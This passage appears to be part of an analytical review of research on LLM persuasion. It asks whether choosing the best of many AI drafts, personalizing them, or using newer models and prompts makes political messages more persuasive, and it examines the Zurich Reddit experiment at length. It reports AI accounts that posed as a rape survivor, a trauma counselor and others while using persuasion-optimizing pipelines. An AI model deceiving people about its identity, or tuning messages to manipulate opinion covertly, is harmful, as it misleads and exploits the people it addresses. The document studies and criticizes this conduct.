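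| Change | Difference in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 pp | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Selection, chat-tuned models | +2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | +2.29 pp | 1.84 to 2.75 |
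| Ten times the training computation | +1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Selection, developer-trained models | +0.63 pp | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Personalization | +0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | +0.26 pp | −0.17 to 0.69 |

Switching from one version of GPT-4o to another that OpenAI released less than eight months later increased persuasion by more than four times as much as selection did in Study 3. Rewriting the prompt increased it by almost three times as much as selection. Neither change required a reward model or training conversations.

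Some rows are stronger evidence about causes than others. The figures for selection, prompts, personalization and conversation come from randomized comparisons. The scale estimate is a line fitted through 17 models, and among developer-trained models alone the slope was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. A commercial model ten times larger might therefore be no more persuasive, and the March 2025 GPT-4o did beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are apparently much larger. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is reliable evidence that the newer one was more persuasive, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company could deliberately reproduce the improvement.

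A sender can also combine these methods. Someone who already uses the newest model and the best prompt can add a selector, and if the gain persists there, 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points may be worth having in a campaign that reaches millions of people. The table supports a narrower claim, that selection should be among the last methods a sender tries.

### How persuasive models are without selection

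More recent experiments show how persuasive a single unselected reply can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four between October 2025 and May 2026. The three on political opinion compared human persuaders with models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using the prompt for facts and evidence. In the first two, the models averaged a persuasive effect of 13.9 pp. Elite debaters reached 8.3 pp, or 9.7 pp after about eight hours with a tool that showed them how the AI would have argued in their place. In the third, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, reached 6.9 pp.

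No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. The researchers made 318 of these estimates, counting 43 debaters twice because they took part both before and after coaching, and the highest was 9.9 percentage points.

The methods section describes prompts but no selector. The models also answered in under a second on average, which would leave little time to write and score a dozen drafts of nearly 300 words. So these models outperformed the experts without selection.

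*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with real campaign advertising on two American issues. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some of the 12,988 participants talked with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of participants to the intended side. A technical fault had left the human video for that issue blank, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study, reweighted to resemble the new sample.

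These numbers count people who ended up on one side, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The comparison also varies both the source and the format, since the human message was a video of under a minute and the AI had a conversation with a median of seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. This is useful to a campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the models argue better than people would in the same format.

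Chen and colleagues randomized the model and the prompt but did not test a selector. They reused the UK experiments' prompt for facts and evidence and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the share of people persuaded from 17.1% to 12.7%. The 2.29 pp gain in the UK experiments is thus an average over particular models, and a sender with a new model would have to test prompts again. That weakens the claim that prompting can replace selection without extra work, though comparing two or three prompts on people still takes much less work than training a reward model.

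### An average of zero, and leads of several points

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* seems to contradict these results. It found that models and humans were about equally persuasive on average, with a Hedges' g of 0.02 (p = .53). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a small correction for sample size. If that standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, a g of 0.02 would be half a point, and the AI's 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters would be a g of about 0.18.

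The studies' dates and formats explain most of the conflict. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 estimates came from the GPT-3 family, and seven came from experiments in which people read one fixed text. The UK experiments found that GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, so a set of mostly fixed-text studies leaves out much of what newer systems can do.

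Nearly half of the 17,422 participants came from an earlier study by Chen and Kalla's group, which had found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign advertising. When the group repeated the comparison in a similar setting with newer models, the chatbots outperformed the advertising. This is probably the best evidence that the models improved, since much of the rest of the design stayed the same.

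Message length also matters. In the expert study, unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. The models lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write at human length and speed. Experiments that compare one short AI text with one short human text remove the same advantage, so one would expect them to find a difference near zero, especially with weaker models.

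The studies' results also varied widely around the average of zero. About 76% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Model, format and subject together accounted for 82% of the real variation, but with only 12 estimates, an analysis with several factors can fit almost anything, and no single factor was significant alone. The meta-analysis recorded each experiment's model, format, length, personalization and several other features, but not whether anyone had chosen the AI messages from a larger set. The pooled average therefore can't be read as a measurement of unselected messages, and it doesn't estimate what selection adds.

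### Extending the result to current models

The two 2026 studies show that a sender can be very persuasive without selection, but neither tested whether selection would add to that. A model that reaches 13.9 pp with one draft might reach 14 or 17 with the best of 20. The UK experiments provide stronger evidence on this question because they compared the same models with and without selection.

The studies cited here tested selection only with GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 models. The newest of these date from early 2025. None of the studies tested selection with a Claude or Gemini model, or with later models such as GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.

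Selection may add less to current models because their replies already contain many factual claims. In the expert study, unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version, and their persuasive effect was 4.2 pp higher. Across conditions, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If claims account for the whole difference, a thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 pp and a thirty-eighth only about 0.1 pp. A selector that helped partly by picking more informative drafts would then add less.

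Study 3 offers weak evidence against this view, because the most persuasive models gained the most from selection. The gain might also depend on the reader, since drafts that are equally good on average could still suit different people.

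## The view that selection pays when done for each person

One reply might persuade readers who worry about cost but not those who worry about fairness, and another might do the opposite. A selector with information about each reader could then pick the reply more likely to persuade that person, even if neither reply is more persuasive for the public as a whole. Political campaigns call this microtargeting. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment that chose among finished video advertisements. In experiments with LLMs, personal information has usually added less than 1 percentage point or nothing detectable.

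### When choosing per person helps

Suppose an audience has two groups of equal size, and a sender has two messages. The table gives the persuasive effect of each message in two cases.

| Case and message | Effect on group A | Effect on group B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups rank the messages differently, message 1 | 10 pp | 4 pp | 7 pp |
| Groups rank the messages differently, message 2 | 3 pp | 9 pp | 6 pp |
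| Groups rank the messages alike, message 1 | 10 pp | 4 pp | 7 pp |
| Groups rank the messages alike, message 2 | 6 pp | 3 pp | 4.5 pp |

When the groups rank the messages differently, a sender who must use one message for everyone picks message 1 and achieves 7 pp. Sending message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B raises this to 9.5 pp, a gain of 2.5 pp. When the groups rank the messages alike, message 1 is best for everyone, so choosing per group gains nothing. Message 1 still moves group A two and a half times as far as group B in that case, which would help a sender decide whom to contact but not which message to send.

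Errors in selection quickly reduce the gain. If the selector puts each person in the right group with probability q, the average effect in the first case is 3.5 + 6q pp. At q = 0.58 this is about 7 pp, the same as sending everyone message 1, and a less accurate selector does worse.

The gain from targeting also depends on the comparison message. In the first case, a message picked at random would achieve 6.5 pp, so perfect targeting beats it by 3 pp. But 0.5 pp of that gain could be had by sending everyone message 1, which requires no personal information.

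The formula for the selection gain extends to this problem. Suppose a candidate's effect on a reader is the sum of a general part, which is the same for everyone, and an independent personal part, with standard deviations g and p. A perfect selector then gains m × g without personal information and m × √(g² + p²) with it. With 16 candidates, g = 2 pp and p = 1 pp, personal information raises the gain only from 3.54 to 3.96 pp. If g is 0.5 pp instead, it raises the gain from 0.89 to 1.98 pp. Choosing per person should therefore help most when the drafts are about equally good on average, as may be the case with developer-trained models.

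Researchers disagree about how much people's rankings of political messages differ. Harukawa (2021) contrasts a large study of US presidential campaign advertisements, which found small average effects that varied little between people, with psychological research in which knowledge of the audience made messages more effective.

### Choosing advertisements for subgroups

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested selection by predicted effect directly. According to MIT News' *Study*, the researchers showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements for it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. They then trained a model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best for people with given characteristics.

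In a second phase, over 5,000 participants each saw the advertisement that had performed best overall, a random one, the one the model selected for them, or only the basic information. Selection based on a single characteristic, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding characteristics such as ideology, age and moral values did not increase the benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign.

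This is good evidence that rankings can differ between groups. The comparison message was the best single advertisement, so the 70% is a gain beyond what ordinary testing would have achieved, and the second phase measured the effects again. However, the gain is still small in absolute terms if the original effect is small. If the best advertisement moved opinion by 2 pp, the targeted ones would have added 1.4 pp. Video advertisements also probably vary more than a dozen drafts that one model writes from one prompt.

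The finding that one characteristic was enough weakens the case for selecting messages for each person separately. A campaign could instead test its messages among Democrats and Republicans and make only two selections, the most persuasive message for each party.

More detailed data did help in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which examined messages meant to steer shoppers towards efficient light bulbs. Choosing a message for each shopper based on 20 characteristics gave an average energy intensity of 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best single message. With ten characteristics, targeting gave 1.86 and the best single message gave 1.87. Each drop of 0.01 can mean more than 0.5% less energy use. The characteristics that predict which message works probably differ between light bulbs and immigration policy.

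### Messages written for the individual

Most LLM experiments personalize only how messages are written and don't select among them. They are still relevant to the argument, because tailoring can help only if different people respond to different things. But their results also depend on how well the model tailors.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

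When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. This difference combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, though that difference could be due to chance.

The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). The original article gave P = 0.04 because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected that September in *Author Correction*. They now write that this comparison cannot establish an additional advantage from personalization. The result is suggestive, and each group had only 150 debates.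 GPT-4's arguments also had nearly the same length, readability and vocabulary profile with and without the data, although these measures could miss a change in which arguments it used.

Research on personality reports more consistent advantages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four studies by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT-written messages matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed messages without personalization. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small but consistent advantages in four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that personality-tailored advertisements still had an advantage despite a pop-up warning.

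*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* measured how persuasive an advertisement seemed on a five-point scale, not whether it changed anyone's opinion. The researchers estimated that replacing a typical mismatch between advertisement and reader with a perfect match would lift about 2,500 of every 100,000 readers above the midpoint of that scale. But a sender's realistic alternative is a good general advertisement, which may do better than a mismatched one.

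Meguellati and colleagues' own experiments, from December 2025, don't test whether tailoring works. In the first, 400 participants compared LLM-written and human-written advertisements, both tailored to openness or neuroticism, and preferred the LLM's 51.1% of the time. The LLM therefore tailored about as well as human experts, but the experiment included no untailored advertisements for comparison. In the second, 800 participants compared advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and preferred the LLM's 59.1% of the time. The two experiments used different advertisements, so they can't show that general appeals beat tailored ones.

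### Tests that found no advantage

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a much larger test than the GPT-4 debates. In it, 8,587 Americans reported ten characteristics, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most participants a 200-word message on one of four policies, using one to nine of these characteristics. Other participants received a message written without personal data, a message tailored to characteristics they didn't have, or no message.

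| Issue | Correctly tailored | Not tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 pp | 6.37 pp | 8.03 pp |
| China sanctions | 7.29 pp | 11.94 pp | 4.21 pp |
| NATO support | 5.62 pp | 8.37 pp | 0.96 pp |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 pp | 1.07 pp | 0.14 pp |
| Weighted average | 4.83 pp | 6.20 pp | 3.12 pp |

On average, tailoring lowered the effect by 1.37 percentage points, but chance could explain that (P = 0.226). The P value implies an interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 percentage points, which excludes a large average benefit but not a small one. Using more characteristics made no detectable difference.

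Hackenburg and Margetts compared two ways of writing messages and did not select among messages in either condition. They call the untailored condition the "best message", but it was an ordinary GPT-4 message written without personal data, not one chosen by testing several.

On NATO, wrongly tailored messages did much worse than correctly tailored ones, so the fit between message and reader mattered there. But an untailored message did better than either. One possible explanation that Hackenburg and Margetts consider is that GPT-4 left out its most broadly convincing arguments to appeal to a stereotype of the reader.

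*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found a similar result. Its AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customized messages did better than a single generic one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that their own experiment does not show personalization to be ineffective. They tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expect other experiments to find advantages to personalization.

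### The personalized reward model

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three further methods on a much larger scale in the UK experiments. In Study 1, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the writing model's prompt. In Study 2, they also fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included personal data. In Studies 2 and 3, they personalized the reward model.

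Across about 92,000 conversations, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. None of the 11 separate estimates was above 1 point. In Study 3, slightly more people left personalized conversations than generic ones (3.6% against 3.0%), but assuming that nobody who left was persuaded lowers the pooled gain only to 0.41 points.

The personalized reward model is the most direct test of selection for each person. About half of its training conversations included information about the participant: the initial rating and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue. During the experiments, the software randomly chose whether to give the model this information when it scored the candidate replies. With the information, the model could in principle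 score the same reply high for one person and low for another.

The supplement lists only one random assignment per participant, to personalized or generic treatment, and that assignment also applied to conversations without a selector. In the personalized treatment, the writing model and the reward model therefore probably both received the participant's data. If so, the selector's contribution is how much more personalization helped when the reward model chose the replies than when there was no selector.

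| Writing models | Effect of personalization without the selector | Effect of personalization with the selector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, chat-tuned | +0.25 pp | +0.89 pp | +0.64 pp |
| Study 2, chat-tuned and fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.02 pp | +0.94 pp | +0.92 pp |
| Study 2, developer-trained | −0.20 pp | +0.78 pp | +0.98 pp |
| Study 3, developer-trained | +0.77 pp | +0.35 pp | −0.42 pp |

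The last column also shows how much personal data increased the selection gain. Its precision-weighted average is 0.32 pp (95% interval −0.27 to 0.90). If only the reward model received the data, the relevant column is conversations with the selector, which averages 0.67 pp (0.24 to 1.10).

The result for the chat-tuned models is more encouraging. Selection added roughly 2.7 pp to their effect with personal data and 1.9 pp without it, although chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 15. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the first row's figure without a selector appears to include about 2,800 conversations from a separate test of deceptive prompts.

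In Study 3, selection added about 0.6 pp with personal data and 1.0 pp without it for developer-trained models, although personal selection should be most valuable for these models because their drafts are similar. The interval for the difference, −1.35 to 0.51 pp, is consistent with a modest benefit from personal data, but not with one large enough to greatly change the results for these models.

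Hackenburg and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that their findings support theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages. A small gain can also mean that the reward model failed to learn which replies suit whom, which is much harder than learning which replies work in general. With two groups of equal size, measuring the difference between their responses as precisely as the average response takes four times as many people. The 56,283 training conversations may have been too few to learn such differences.

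The generic reward model also chose different messages for different people, because it took the conversation so far into account. Someone who objects to the cost of a policy in their first message has already provided the most useful information for choosing a reply. The experiment therefore measured only what survey answers add to what people reveal while talking, and the total value of adapting to the individual could be larger.

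### Why the results differ

The results conflict much less when they use the same comparison. The 81.2% in the GPT-4 debates and the results of the Reddit experiment's personalized arm are both relative to humans. Noels and colleagues describe another experiment in which an AI beat ordinary human arguments, but the AI also used personalization and invented statistics, so the two sides differed in three ways. Comparisons with the same model's untailored messages give much weaker results: an uncertain advantage in the GPT-4 debates, no detectable advantage in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment and an advantage of 0.43 percentage points in the UK.

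Small experiments easily disagree because they include too few people to measure a small effect reliably. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they did in the UK, an experiment needs about 19,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 percentage points. Two groups of 150 could reliably detect only a far larger effect. If a small experiment does reach significance, it will usually overstate the effect.

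Message length may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have been important. A long reply can include one argument about cost and another about fairness, so knowing about the reader matters less. Brevity could also explain part of the advantage of tailoring in short advertisements, though none of these experiments varied both length and personalization.

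Differences in the amount of personal data explain less. The UK participants explained their views in their own words and provided a detailed profile, yet the gain remained small. Tappin and colleagues achieved their advantage with one characteristic, but their first phase had measured how people with that characteristic responded to the same advertisements. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, GPT-4 had up to nine characteristics but no such measurements, so it had to guess what would convince a person with those characteristics.

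The result also depends on whether the writer or the selector gets the personal data. A writer that tailors badly replaces a good general message with a worse one, as apparently happened with the messages on China sanctions. A selector can avoid that loss if it chooses from both tailored and untailored drafts and predicts their effects well enough to keep the untailored one when it is better. The UK experiments used one prompt per conversation, so they did not test selection from such a mix. It could produce a larger gain than the personalized reward model did, but only if the selector can predict how readers differ in their responses, which is harder to learn than a message's average effect.

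## Whether the Reddit experiment shows an effect of selection

Researchers at the University of Zurich combined personalization and selection in an experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum between November 2024 and March 2025. An LLM judge chose each comment from 16 drafts, and the comments earned deltas, which users award for changing their view, three to six times as often as human ones. The experiment can't show how much selection contributed to this result, because the researchers never posted unselected drafts for comparison. It does look like good evidence that selected messages persuade people outside surveys, since the readers had posted for their own reasons and did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers did not have these readers' consent, and they gave up publishing the full study after an outcry.

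### From a post to a reply

*Can AI Change Your View?*, a short preliminary write-up by researchers whose names remain undisclosed, describes the experiment's method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with web search, first screened new posts and removed those that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms, keeping the arms similar in topic and readability.

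In the generic arm, the writing models received only the post. In the personalized arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The inference prompt, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, listed clues such as regional slang for location and mentions of a first job for age. It also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In the third arm, called community-aligned, the writing model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

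The remaining steps were the same in every arm. The writers produced 16 candidates, and an LLM judge picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. An account that did not disclose its use of AI posted the message after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically around 15.

In the generic and personalized arms, the candidates came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the tournament could select among models as well as among drafts. Drafts from three models probably differ more than drafts from one, which would give the tournament a more varied set to select from than the reward model had in the UK experiments.

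### The delta rates and the missing posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that had since been removed from the forum.

| Group | Share of comments earning a delta | 95% interval | Share of active users with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% | 99.4% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% | 98.7% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5 to 14% | 88.9% |
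| Human comments | 2.7% | 2 to 3% | – |

The last column compares each arm with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The generic arm beat even 96.5% of the most successful of these people, those who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Careless or inexperienced human commenters therefore don't explain the whole gap.

The personalized arm led the generic arm by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment can't show whether the inferred personal details helped.

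The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a much lower success rate of 7.7%. This is compatible with the published rates, which cover only the 478 analysed posts. Those rates imply about 70 deltas, an average of nearly 15%. The other 67 deltas must then have come from the roughly 1,300 comments outside the analysis, about 5% of which succeeded.

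Many of those 1,300 comments must have been on the 583 posts that the researchers dropped. Others belonged to accounts that Reddit had silenced. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, so other users could no longer see those accounts' comments or award them deltas.

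Follow-up replies in the same discussions explain little of the difference. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments, which were spread over 1,515 discussions. The researchers' evaluation included only 1,061 posts, about 450 fewer, so the accounts must also have commented outside it. Some of these comments may date from an earlier phase of the project, but the preliminary write-up has no breakdown that would confirm this.

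Even 7.7% is nearly three times the human rate, so the choice of denominator affects the size of the AI's lead much more than whether the AI leads.

### Every arm used the tournament

Random assignment supports comparisons between the three AI arms. But all three used 16 drafts and a tournament, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of selection, and neither does the comparison with humans.

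The researchers could easily have added an arm with unselected drafts. For some posts, they could have drawn one of the 16 drafts at random and posted it under the same accounts, after the same review and delay.

However, adding an arm of unselected drafts, the same size as the others, would have allowed the experiment to detect only a very large gain from selection. Each arm had about 160 analysed posts. With a 17% success rate for selected drafts, a comparison of two arms that size would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference only if unselected drafts succeeded at most about 7% of the time. Detecting an improvement from 12% to 17% would have required about 770 posts per arm, more than the whole analysis contained.

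The AI's lead over humans also doesn't imply that selection did much. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, models persuaded people more than elite debaters did, and the researchers describe no selector. Those experiments used conversations with paid participants, so we can't infer exact effects on Reddit from them, but they make it plausible that unselected drafts would also have been more persuasive than most human comments there.

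### How much a tournament of 16 can add

The tournament's design somewhat limits its contribution. If the judge picks the better of any two drafts with probability 0.7, the best of the 16 wins all four rounds 24% of the time (0.7⁴), while a random pick would select it 6% of the time.

The tournament's winner is usually still a good draft. If F is the share of drafts below some level of quality and p is the judge's accuracy, the share of surviving drafts below that level after one round is (2p − 1)F² + 2(1 − p)F. With p = 0.7, this is 0.4F² + 0.6F, and applying it four times gives the distribution of the winner's quality. The winner comes from the better half of the drafts 85% of the time and from the best quarter 61% of the time, and the worst of the 16 drafts wins less than 1% of the time.

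If the drafts' quality follows a normal distribution, the winner is on average 0.86 standard deviations better than an average draft. With a perfect judge it would be 1.77 standard deviations better, so this tournament achieves about half of the possible gain. A selector that scored every draft and was right on 70% of pairs overall would achieve slightly more, about 1.04 standard deviations, because most of its mistakes would be between nearly equal drafts. The judge in this calculation is just as likely to make a mistake when one draft is excellent and the other is terrible.

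If the judge compared every pair three times, the majority decided, and its errors were independent, its accuracy would rise from 70% to 78% and the best draft would win 38% of the time. But a model that overrates confident prose will probably make the same mistake all three times.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the gap with humans selection could explain. Suppose an ordinary AI draft earned a delta 2.7% of the time, the same rate as a human comment. Selection would help most if 2.7% of the drafts were certain to earn a delta and the rest were certain not to, because the drafts would then differ as much as possible. Even then, a judge that was right on 70% of pairs would raise the rate only to about 10%, well short of the generic arm's 16.8%. To reach 16.8%, the judge would need to be right on about 81% of pairs.

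With a 70% judge, ordinary drafts in the generic arm would have to succeed at least 4.8% of the time for the winners to reach 16.8%. If all the drafts for a post were equally good, ordinary drafts would also have succeeded 16.8% of the time. The generic arm's result is therefore compatible with a selection gain of anywhere from zero to 12 percentage points, even before allowing for sampling error. The upper end is unrealistic because it requires drafts that either always or never succeed, but the published results don't narrow the range further.

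The 70% accuracy is an assumption. The researchers did not report how often their judge preferred the draft that would have persuaded the poster more, and they could not have measured this because they posted only one draft under each post.

### Other explanations for the gap with humans

The AI's speed probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The AI usually replied within about 15 minutes, when a post had few competing comments and its author was probably still reading, which could have given it an advantage. But the researchers report that their results held after they controlled for the time between a post and its comments, though they give no figures for this check.

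If anything, the definition of the human baseline favored the humans. It included only direct replies to a post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view, so expressions of agreement did not lower the baseline. The researchers also counted a human comment as successful if anyone earned a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it, so a weak comment could count as successful because of someone else's better argument.

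Leaving out the discarded posts could have raised the AI's measured success rate. ChangeMyView requires people to respond to challenges within three hours, and posts by people who don't are presumably more likely to be deleted. The 478 remaining posts would then come disproportionately from people who stayed to argue and had more opportunity to award deltas. Whether this inflates the gap between the AI and the human baseline depends on whether the baseline also left out deleted posts, which the researchers don't specify.

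The possible bias is limited. If the baseline included deleted posts, and human comments on them never earned a delta, the human rate on surviving posts would be at most 2.7% divided by 0.45, or 6%. That would reduce the generic arm's advantage from six times the human rate to a little under three times. Similarly, if every deleted post counted as a failure for the AI, its three arms together would have succeeded about 6.6% of the time, still more than double the human baseline.

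Human commenters also chose which posts to answer, whereas software assigned posts to the AI. Someone who comments only on hard questions will earn fewer deltas than an equally skilled person who picks easy ones. Some of the "human" comments may also have been written by machines. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to improve their arguments. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, published by the University of Melbourne, criticizes the study for lacking controls for bots, trolls, deleted posts and the workings of the delta system. These criticisms apply mainly to the comparison with humans, because random assignment should spread bots and trolls evenly across the AI arms.

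The most troubling explanation is that the AI lied about who it was. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counselor, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM to label the archived comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience, which the AI could not have had. A model can invent a relevant experience for any post, including those where a truthful human commenter would have none.

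The invented identities probably appeared outside the personalized arm too, although The Decoder suggests they were part of that arm. If each arm supplied about a third of the comments, the personalized arm alone could not account for invented identities in 42.9% of them. The archive doesn't show which arm a comment belonged to, so nobody outside the team can check this directly.

Jaidka and Ahmed also do not compare the delta rates of comments with and without false identities, so the effect of the lies is unknown. It could also overlap with the effect of selection. A moving personal story may well win a tournament judged on persuasiveness, and the published procedure includes no penalty for making one up. If such stories tended to win, selection would have increased the number of false stories posted. Comparing the posted comments with the losing drafts would show whether this happened,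 but the archive contains only the posted comments.

### The weaker fine-tuned arm

The community-aligned arm used the same number of drafts and the same kind of tournament as the other two arms, but earned deltas about half as often. Its rate was 7.8 percentage points lower than the generic arm's, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15, so much of the gap could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that a tournament can't make up for a model that writes less persuasive drafts.

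It is less clear why the writer was weaker. It was trained to imitate human comments that had earned deltas. As with the fine-tuning on successful conversations in the UK experiments, a single success is a noisy sign of quality, so the model may have learned the forum's style without becoming more persuasive. The training may even have made GPT-4o less persuasive by replacing some of its usual way of arguing with that of people who succeed far less often.

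But the lower rate could also come from the selection step. All 16 drafts in this arm came from one model rather than three, so they may have been more alike, leaving the judge less variety to choose from. The judge may also have been worse at ranking casual, forum-style comments than polished chatbot prose. The average draft in this arm could then have been nearly as good as one in the generic arm, and a smaller gain from selection could account for the difference. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing unselected drafts from both arms.

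### The moderators' disclosure and the university's response

In April 2024, the researchers asked an ethics committee at the University of Zurich to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. The committee called the planned study on online forums "exceptionally challenging". According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the last two points. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not ask the moderators or users for permission.

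The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators asked them to apologize and not to publish, and filed a complaint with the university. On April 26, the moderators posted *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) to tell the forum's users what had happened. They also accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" that the committee had reviewed to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again.

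The researchers replied that they had to keep participants unaware because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and real manipulators would not announce themselves. They added that a team member had reviewed every comment and that none advocated harmful positions. The university's committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but judged that the risks were minimal and that the findings were important enough to make suppressing them disproportionate. It also had no legal power to prevent publication.

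Other researchers were much harsher. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, condemned the study in The Atlantic, which used her words as its headline. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado rejects the claim that deceiving people without their consent is low-risk. In the same article, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argues that the study also harmed the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people. The human review offers little reassurance on these points, since the comment by the supposed rape survivor passed it.

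Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. It also told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which fits the 21 early shadow bans. The researchers had written that no user voiced a suspicion that the experiment's comments came from AI, and took this as a sign that AI botnets could blend into online communities. Reddit detected the accounts considerably better than its users did, though 13 accounts remained active for months.

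Within days of the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologized to the forum's users and said they had permanently stopped using the data, so the preliminary write-up will probably remain the only account of the results. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive preserves the comments the accounts posted, but it can't be used to estimate how much selection increased their influence because it lacks the experimental arm for each comment and the drafts that weren't selected.

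### Testing selection with consent

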